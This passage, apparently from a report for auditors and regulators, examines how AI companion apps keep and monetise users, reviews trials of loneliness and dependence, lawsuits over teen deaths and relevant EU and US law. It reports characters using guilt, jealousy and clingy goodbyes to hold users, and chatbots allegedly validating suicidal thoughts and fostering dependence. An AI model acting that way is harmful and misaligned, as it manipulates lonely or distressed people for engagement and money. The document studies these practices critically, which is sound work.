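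Daily rewards and levels give people reasons to return that have little to do with conversation. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so a user who collects the free coins is likely to see the offer every day. The three apps also assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, and certain actions raise the level and unlock features such as greater "intimacy". A streak also takes something away when the user misses a day. The auditor should skip a day on purpose and note what the account loses.

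Notifications can continue the relationship outside the app. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users currency for turning notifications on. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend. When she went to her boyfriend's city, she got notifications in the character's voice asking why she was with a person instead of the character. The notifications offered nothing for sale but used her affection for the character to bring her back to an app that sells subscriptions.

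Discounts after an absence are the mechanism with the least evidence. Rauh and colleagues reported that some characters expressed worry when the user had been away, but they reported no cheaper offers. Their longest absence was only 25 hours, and a company trying to win back lost customers would probably wait longer. An auditor can leave accounts idle for 3, 7, 14 and 30 days and check the subscription page, email and notifications each time. A discount isn't harmful in itself, so the auditor should check whether it comes with a message about how much the character has suffered, and whether the price rises once the user is back to using the app regularly.

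### Small developers who read the chats

In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026), several developers of small companion apps openly explained their motives, which outsiders usually have to infer from the product. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from Paris. The site told users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companions, but Campo could read all of them and did.

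Campo described how the site makes money from this use. Free users get 10 messages a day, and subscriptions cost $12.49 or $24.99 a month. People can design a character's appearance for free, but meet a paywall when they press "create", after putting in the effort. If a user doesn't reply for several days, the site automatically emails them a message based on their last conversation. Campo's example was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

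Of all the selling tactics documented here, this email comes closest to emotional profiling. The system keeps something the user confided and uses it to bring them back to a product that sells subscriptions. But the system sends the email because the user has gone silent, and Campo didn't describe any system that infers a user's mood. Someone who had chatted happily about football would presumably get an email about football.

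There is also no evidence that the email works. Seewa had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month, so it can't have had more than about eight subscribers. Larger sites face the same incentive. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter and later sold it, said the aim was to "just maximise engagement". Luong said the site had 100,000 users, who spent an average of about 30 minutes a day on it, and that the top 1% spent three to four hours.

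Dennis Colley's HereHaven gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies and extra personas, so a lonely user can keep talking without paying. On Seewa, the same user would run out of free messages after ten and might be in the middle of a difficult conversation. An auditor should therefore note what the user was talking about when the free messages ran out.

### A coding sheet for auditors

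An auditor can use one row of a spreadsheet for each message or screen that tries to keep the user or sell something. The table explains the columns and fills them in for an invented case:

| Column | What to record | Denise's companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What happened just before, such as a goodbye, a tap, a lost level or three days of silence | She says good night at 1:50 am |
| Message | The exact words, a screenshot, and whether they come from the character or the app | The character mentions a voice message it has recorded for her |
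| Emotion invoked | The feeling that the wording appeals to, such as curiosity, guilt, jealousy or fear of loss | Curiosity |
| Purchase offered | The item, its price in real money, and the number of taps between the message and the payment | A voice message for 60 coins; the smallest pack costs $1.99; two taps |
| Ease of refusal | The taps needed to refuse, the size of each button, the character's reaction, and when the offer returns | Three taps; a small grey "X"; the character sounds hurt; the offer returns the next night |

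Two people should separately fill in the coding sheet from the same recordings. They can judge which emotion a message appeals to only from its wording, because a test persona has no feelings to report. The sheet should allow "none" as an answer so that coders don't have to assign an emotion such as guilt to a neutral greeting. It should also include ordinary messages so that the auditor can count how many goodbyes ended without pressure.

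The coders should describe the message before deciding whether it is manipulative. Rauh and colleagues' reviewers disagreed most about patterns that their set questions didn't cover, such as a character's thanks after a purchase. Keeping the description separate lets a regulator apply a different standard to the same evidence.

The purchase column will often be empty, as it would be for every goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. A delayed goodbye can still earn money through advertising, which was Talkie's largest source of income. PolyBuzz and Chai also carried advertisements. To connect a goodbye to income, the auditor should count the advertisements and purchase prompts that appear after the persona first says goodbye and before it leaves.

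### Tactics for everyone and tactics triggered by distress

Published evidence supports the claim that companion apps use these tactics on users in general, but it doesn't show any app choosing a tactic because it has inferred that the user is lonely, grieving or short of money.

The farewell audit was very unlikely to detect such a choice. It used GPT-4o to chat casually from new accounts, and the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges. De Freitas and colleagues reasonably conclude that these replies are the apps' default behaviour, though they don't know whether the cause is training, the company's instructions or something else. Rauh and colleagues used one ordinary persona per app, so they could not compare it with another persona on the same app.

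The interviews come a little closer to showing emotional profiling. One man's Kindroid companion claimed that it was autistic, like him, and that its family had disliked this. He said the connection helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. The character was responding to things he had told it, and he spent money partly because of that. But a language model responds to whatever is in the conversation, and he may have set up the character that way himself. There is no sign that Kindroid stored a label for his distress or used one to time an offer.

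A tactic used on everyone alike can still affect vulnerable people more. Someone who talks to a companion every night will say goodbye more often and collect more daily rewards than an occasional user, so they will face more pressure to stay and see more offers. An assessor can report this unequal exposure without claiming that the app profiled anyone.

To test whether an app reacts to distress, the assessor can give two personas the same number of exchanges and the same goodbye, but have only one mention a bereavement. If an app pressures users after 37% of goodbyes, detecting a rise to 50% takes about 227 goodbyes per persona, at the same significance level and power as in the advertising audit. That is slightly more than the 200 per app that De Freitas and colleagues collected. Each goodbye should come from a new account, or at least from one with no memory of earlier chats.

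A difference would show that the app responds to what the persona disclosed in that conversation. To test whether the effect lasts, the assessor can have both personas return a few days later, chat about something neutral and say goodbye again.

A simpler test is possible on Replika. Rauh and colleagues found that its sign-up process includes a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. The assessor can create accounts that differ only in the mental health answers, send them all the same messages, and compare the goodbyes, notifications and subscription offers over several weeks. A consistent difference would show that Replika uses those answers, but not that it infers distress, because the user would have stated it.

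## Measuring harm to people who use chatbots for emotional support

To establish the fifth link, an assessor has to show that Denise ended up lonelier, more depressed, poorer or emotionally dependent on the app. A clingy goodbye may keep her there for another minute or two, but that alone does little harm. Users are emotionally dependent on a chatbot if being without it distresses them or if relying on it displaces human support. Several good trials since 2025 have measured loneliness and dependence, and most of the average effects they found are small. Researchers have studied financial harm far less.

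### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a chatbot, or one version of it, changes people on average | Usually lasts a few weeks |
| Study that follows users over time | Whether a change in use comes before a change in mood | Something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both |
| One-off survey | How common loneliness or dependence is among users | Can't show which came first |
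| Platform data | What people wrote or did, and how often | Reveals little about their lives elsewhere |
| Case report or interview | That a kind of harm can happen, and how it unfolded | Can't show how common it is |
| Court filing | What one side says happened, sometimes with chat logs | Its author wants to win a case |

The table lists evidence about causes from strongest to weakest, but rare harms may appear only near the bottom. If a chatbot contributed to the death of one user in every 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including such a case.

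### Why heavy users would be lonelier anyway

Suppose 300 of an app's 1,000 users were lonely before they installed it. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 700. The app has no effect on anyone's loneliness. A survey would find this:

| Users | Number | Lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 220 | 150 | 68% |
| Light | 780 | 150 | 19% |

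Heavy users are more than three times as likely to be lonely, even though the app had no effect on them. If the app instead helped 30 of the 150 lonely heavy users stop being lonely, the share of heavy users who are lonely would fall to 55%, still nearly three times the comparison group's 19%.

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring loneliness at the start and comparing people who began at the same level, but this doesn't account for events that happen later. If Denise had filled in a questionnaire in March, she would have reported a husband and a normal social life. His death in April made her lonelier and led her to use the app more, so her answers would make it look as if the app had caused her loneliness.

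Random assignment can separate the two explanations. Researchers could take 2,000 people like these and give the app to a randomly chosen half. In the group without the app, 300 of the 1,000 people would be lonely. The number in the other group would be about 300 if the app did nothing and about 270 if it helped as in the example. The researchers have to compare everyone in the two groups, including people who hardly opened the app. If they compare only heavy and light users within the group that received it, they again can't separate the two explanations.

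### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a topic (a personal question each day, an impersonal one, or whatever the person liked).

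The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble. Their findings rest on rather different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
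| People given personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent |
| People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent, and saw others less | Correlation |
| Across all conditions, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly | Comparison of before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot |

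The link with heavy use is the most alarming of these findings, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so the result doesn't simply reflect lonely people signing up. However, people whose lives got worse during the month may have chatted more as a result.

Even the trial's heavy users also spent relatively little time chatting. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. OpenCharacter's founder said that site's users average about 30 minutes, so the trial may be weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

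Even the randomised comparisons may be distorted, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned mode had affected. People who typed spent 4.4 minutes a day with it, compared with 6.2 for those with the engaging voice. The effects were also tiny, with voice coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that the daily conversations shifted people's preferences for whom to confide in towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Fang and colleagues had found that personal topics went with slightly less dependence on the chatbot. An assessor who measures only dependence or only preference could therefore miss the change in the other.

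Shi and colleagues also ran experiments in which people chose whether to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then were randomly assigned to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had first chosen a person. Some people who would prefer to talk to a friend may use an app at night because no friend is available.

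### Trials that changed the chatbot or took it away

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use one version for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday over four weeks.

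The friendlier versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. People who had used them also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of friendliness.

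Talking to a friendlier chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political chats helped people rather than because the emotional ones harmed them. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations also made no difference to health, which is some evidence against the idea that memory alone makes these products much more harmful.

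Averages could still hide a vulnerable group, so Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals. About 23% of people grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. When the friendly version was combined with emotional topics, as in a companion app, the estimate was one more for every 11. The pattern is a warning sign, but a person could show it and still be well.

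The other strong recent trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16. They also saw more people. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas that they would normally have got from ChatGPT. Their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

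This kind of design separates a chatbot's effect from the habits of people who choose it, but the results don't easily apply to Denise. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. All of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably never joined. The dropout rate was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), though the results held up when the researchers allowed for this.

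People who used AI for longer each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, but those who had held an account for longer did gain more. If minutes of use caused loneliness directly, one would expect the gain to depend on daily use rather than on how long people had held an account.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Companion apps can make people feel better for a while. De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. User reviews of companion apps also suggested that the apps reduce loneliness, though people who write reviews aren't typical users. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas cautioned that chatbots for lonely older people or young men would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

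Chatbots' benefit for loneliness is harder to find over several weeks. A university team randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam left students in a less negative mood than journaling did, and the researchers found no sign that it made anyone lonelier.

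A trial of a real companion app reached a similar result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 participants to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks, and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika at the follow-up four weeks later.

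These results are compatible because a conversation can lift someone's mood that evening without giving them anyone to see at the weekend. An app that surveys users right after a chat will therefore tend to get favourable answers, so an assessor should ask for measurements taken weeks later. The trials also studied students, who have plenty of people around them. The UBC researchers suggest that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as older adults, and a newly widowed user may be closer to that group.

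### Why a therapy chatbot can't vouch for a companion

The clearest benefits come from chatbots that specialists designed for treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, which they had trained on evidence-based therapy, with 106 people who had depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

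These percentages measure change from people's own earlier scores, and many people with depression improve somewhat without treatment. The better evidence is that Therabot users improved more than people on a waiting list, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports. Even this comparison may overstate the chatbot's benefit a little, because people on a waiting list know they are not getting the treatment.

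The benefit looks smaller across more trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 people and found that these chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a modest but useful effect. Eight studies of anxiety found almost no effect. The depression results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

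Even one session with a chatbot may help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which people recovering from a breakup either had one conversation with a chatbot designed to change unhelpful beliefs or only filled in questionnaires. The conversation reduced distress, and the reduction lasted. However, a companion app would have trouble selling yearly plans if its users felt better after one visit and left.

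Therabot's developers don't accept comparisons between it and companion apps, though a company might cite results like these to defend its app because both products are language models that give sympathetic replies. The developers wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The Therabot trial tested one program on people with known diagnoses and measured their symptoms. Companion apps are open to anyone, may change models without notice and succeed commercially when people keep using them. The researchers also warned that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a crisis when no clinician oversees it, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

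Researchers have to compare a therapy chatbot with an ordinary one to find out how much its special design matters. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) set up such a pilot in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, dividing 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and questionnaires alone. With about 60 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the average benefit for depression in the combined studies. An assessor should treat a company's claim of therapeutic benefit as unproven until the company has tested its own app.

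### Following users for a year

Trials seldom last longer than a month, so evidence about longer use comes from people who chose to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Using one question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but that this use didn't predict a further loss of connection.

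Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other, as Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness appeared only with the cruder measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain so, and those who did had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being, and the indirect link was very small, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations.

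The researchers measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether the companion displaced friends or people turned to it after losing friends. Also, 63% of participants dropped out. People who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the users an assessor would worry about most.

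*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used public Reddit posts to compare Replika users with other people over time. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

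The same researchers interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to an AI during loneliness, grief or a breakup. This weakens the case that the Reddit results are causal, because matching people on their earlier posts can't account for a breakup they never wrote about.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

A chatbot that does little harm on average can still fail a user badly on one night, so an assessor has to test its replies to people in danger. OpenAI published results of this kind in October 2025, alongside its estimates of how many users show signs of distress. It graded two versions of GPT-5 on conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty:

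| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote the guidelines, picked the conversations and built the automated grader, so the scores are more useful for comparing versions than for judging safety. The low figures in the first column are the most informative, because the public had been using that version for about two months and its responses met OpenAI's guidelines in roughly a quarter of the hard conversations about delusions and similar symptoms. Both versions are more than a year old, and later models could be better or worse.

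Fang and colleagues' trial studied real conversations, though with the even older GPT-4o. An automated classifier flagged about 4% of the neutral voice's messages, and about 3% of the engaging voice's, for overlooking a user's distress and failing to suggest contacting another person. It flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages, compared with 3% of messages in text mode, for ignoring signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space. An app that passes a typed crisis test can therefore do worse in voice mode.

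Most crises develop over several messages. *CoMPASS*, a benchmark published in November 2026, scores replies to simulated users who withdraw from other people over many turns and come to treat the chatbot as one of their most important relationships. The cases are deliberately extreme, so that encouraging the user would be wrong whatever one thinks of AI companions in general. Someone like Denise, who has stopped mentioning her friends, might be at an early stage of such a conversation.

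An assessor should run tests like these on the app itself, with its persona and memory switched on, and repeat them after each update.

### Grief when the product changes

Updates can also cause harm directly. Replika users have reported intense loss when the company's policies or technical changes suddenly altered or ended the relationship, according to research that *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people who had grown used to a companion's attention and affection were upset when its behaviour changed. *CoMPASS* cites a study that found grief over model changes in a Reddit community for people with AI partners.

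These accounts come mostly from people who chose to talk about their attachment, so they can't show how common such grief is. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people who aren't devoted users can also feel a mild form of it. The participants were ordinary adults who had chatted for a few minutes each weekday. Their sadness at conversations ending rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. When the researchers offered participants a chance to say goodbye, 44% took it.

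This grief is evidence of dependence, since the user is distressed when the chatbot is absent. It can also become a source of income. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and, after users protested, brought it back within days for paying subscribers. The people who missed it had the most reason to pay, though this wasn't emotional profiling, since any subscriber could use it.

The sale of Character.AI could cause the same distress on a larger scale. Keeping under-18 accounts out of the sale protects teenagers' data, but some teenagers may lose characters they have talked to for years. A company planning such a change could measure the harm at very little cost by surveying emotionally attached users before and after it.

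### Deaths and lawsuits

Families have sued chatbot companies over several deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he died by suicide as a result of extensive and intimate conversations with the platform's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds, but in May 2025 the judge allowed most of it to proceed.

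That ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not establish that they were true. Character.AI and Google later settled with Garcia and several other families who had sued. The settlements ended those cases before any court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

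Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and undermine that advice in between, so an auditor who only counts referrals could pass a dangerous product. The dispute over his earlier risk is an individual case of the attribution problem. Investigators can learn from chat logs what the chatbot wrote, but not what he would have done without it.

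Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in separate courts on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly claim that the company promised safety while its products were harmful, especially to children. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

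According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It mentioned parental controls and reminders to take a break, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The complaints date only from October, so courts have barely begun to test them.

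The number of suits doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm. The eight states' suits share lawyers and much of their text, and one advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, has helped to file 16 of the private suits. The suits may become most useful to an assessor later, if the courts make OpenAI hand over internal tests and messages. Those might show what the company knew about distressed users, which outside researchers can't learn by running trials.

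### Evidence of lost money

There is much less evidence of financial harm. The state suits mention it briefly, with poor tax advice as an example. Such advice would be a costly mistake by a chatbot, which is quite different from a company selling to someone because they are distressed. The main outcomes in the Fang, Kirk and Zhao trials were loneliness, mood, attachment and similar measures. None of the three was designed to measure spending, debt or refund requests.

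The experiments with sponsored recommendations come closer to measuring harm, but neither recorded a real loss. Wu and colleagues' payday loan test used simulated borrowers, and the sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were no worse than the others.

Company accounts don't settle the question either, because average spending can be low even when a few people lose a lot. The 1.39 million people who paid for Talkie in the first nine months of 2025 spent an average of about $5.44. If 1% of them had accounted for half the total, those 13,900 people would have spent about $270 each. MiniMax didn't publish the distribution, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

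An assessor should ask for spending by percentile, not just the average. Refund requests, disputed card payments and subscriptions cancelled within a few days would help identify purchases that people regretted. The assessor could also compare refund rates for purchases made between 11 pm and 5 am with those for daytime purchases. A higher rate at night would suggest a problem, though people may also regret other things they buy when tired. Low refund rates prove little, because someone who feels attached to a character, or ashamed of the purchase, may not ask for the money back.

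Denise's spending on a companion app becomes financial harm if she misses a bill because of it or can't get out of a plan she no longer wants. Spending $10 a month on the app isn't harmful in itself, and she might consider it money well spent.

### Isolating the effect of profiled offers

None of these studies has isolated the harm from offers based on a user's inferred distress. The trials randomised access to a chatbot, its warmth, its voice or the topic of conversation, but did not test sales offers. The audits of companion apps recorded offers and manipulative messages, but did not track what happened to real users. Even if a trial found that an app made people lonelier, the app's offers might not be the cause.

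A company that already profiles its users could run the missing test. It would take the users its system has flagged as distressed and randomly divide them into three groups:

| Group | What it receives | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Offers chosen or timed using the inference | A against B gives the effect of profiling |
| B | The same number of offers, chosen without it | B against C gives the effect of ordinary selling |
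| C | No offers | |

All three groups would use the same chatbot, so its effect on loneliness would cancel out when the groups are compared. After three months, the company would ask everyone, including people who had stopped using the app, about missed bills, debt, regretted purchases and mood, and check the answers against its payment records.

Suppose 20% of group B miss a bill within the three months and profiled offers raise this to 23%. Using the formula from the advertising audit, the test would need about 2,940 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A company with a large app could easily include that many, but a university would struggle to recruit them.

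Researchers couldn't ethically start targeting distressed people to see whether it hurts them. But if a company already does so, assigning some users to groups B and C stops the targeting for people who would otherwise face it. The company could end the test early if group A was clearly doing worse. A regulator could also ask whether the company has already run a similar test, since firms routinely hold back new offers from a random group to measure their effect on sales. If it has, the groups already exist, and the remaining step is to find out how the people in them are doing.

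## Judging which practices the law forbids

A regulator who could prove that profiled offers hurt people would still have to show that the company had broken a law. None of the main EU and US laws bans emotional profiling as a whole. Each restricts some part of it, and which ones apply depends on the kind of data, the kind of product and the harm. The table lists them as they stood in early December 2026:

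| Law | In force since | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Regulates profiling |
| EU Digital Services Act, advertising rules | February 2024 | Bans some profiling for advertising on online platforms |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans seriously harmful manipulation and exploitation |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Bans unfair selling |
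| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | 1938, for consumer protection | Bans unfair and deceptive practices |
| Washington State's My Health My Data Act | March 2024 | Regulates health data, including inferences |
| Utah's House Bill 452 | May 2025 | Limits advertising in mental health chatbots |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Requires notices and crisis procedures |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | 10 November 2025 | Requires disclosure |
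| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Requires notices, crisis procedures and some protections for minors |

### Inferring a user's state

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act's ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The ban also applies only in workplaces and education, so a companion app may analyse its customers' voices for emotion, but since August 2026 it has had to tell them.

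The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat the way a person types as biometric data. An app that inferred Denise's mood from her typing rhythm would therefore be using emotion recognition, while one that inferred it from what she wrote about the quiet flat would not, even though her words would probably reveal more. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but authorities are likely to follow them.

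The GDPR applies to both methods. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for, and it has to tell people what those purposes are. Keeping Denise's messages for her character's memory is one purpose, and using them to choose offers is another. She also has an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing.

Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, such as sexual orientation and physical or mental health. A company generally needs explicit consent to use these for marketing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, and in 2023 that they apply even if the information is incorrect. A company therefore probably needs explicit consent to use a label of "depressed" for marketing, even if the classifier is wrong.

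However, "short of money", the label a lender would find most useful, is not a special category of data, and neither is "lonely" or "recently widowed". The law protects these labels less, so a company can try to justify using them by its own legitimate interests, as long as the user's interests don't outweigh them.

In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine for Luka, which makes the companion app Replika. According to *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), the authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data and did not clearly tell users what it collected or why. Luka also had no age checks and too few safeguards for sensitive or psychological data. The authority ordered Luka to give Italian users a new privacy policy and a simple way to exercise their rights.

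The Replika case confirms that ordinary data protection law applies to companion apps, but the authority didn't find that Replika had inferred distress to sell upgrades. An assessor who cites the fine as a precedent for emotional profiling would be overstating the authority's findings.

The US has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which lets it act when a company breaks its promises about data. In 2023, BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had shared health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep that information private. The FTC's 2025 orders to seven chatbot companies used a separate power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

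Washington's law is closer to the GDPR. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent to collect such information unless the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for. If Denise lived in Seattle, an app that inferred depression from her sleeping hours to improve its marketing would have trouble justifying that without her consent.

### Using the state to choose advertisements

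The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for users who consent. But it defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and distributes it to the public, which doesn't describe a private chat very well.

The most important example is ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that the Commission chose that category to avoid giving OpenAI legal protection for ChatGPT's own output. As a side effect, the ban on advertising based on sensitive data, which applies to online platforms, doesn't appear to apply to ChatGPT.

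OpenAI would still need Denise's explicit consent under the GDPR before using her depression to choose an advertisement, so this gap is narrower than it may seem. But she can give that consent, perhaps by tapping a button late at night, whereas a platform could not legally do this even with her consent.

From January 2027, OpenAI must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those to users' mental well-being, and publish a searchable record of its advertisements. According to Constantin, the record must cover a year and give each advertisement's advertiser, running time, targeting settings and reach. An assessor could use it to find lenders that advertise in ChatGPT, but it probably won't show the search queries the system wrote about an individual user.

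Companion apps have to be classified one by one. Character.AI lets users publish characters for others, so that part of the service may well be an online platform. An app like Replika, where each person talks privately to their own character, probably isn't. The platform rules also exempt small companies, which would include most one-person sites like Seewa.

The European Commission has since proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and close most of the gap. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would ban all businesses, not only platforms, from targeting advertisements by profiling with special categories of data.

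That ban would not cover financial stress. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. It therefore can't protect anyone before late 2027, and probably won't until later.

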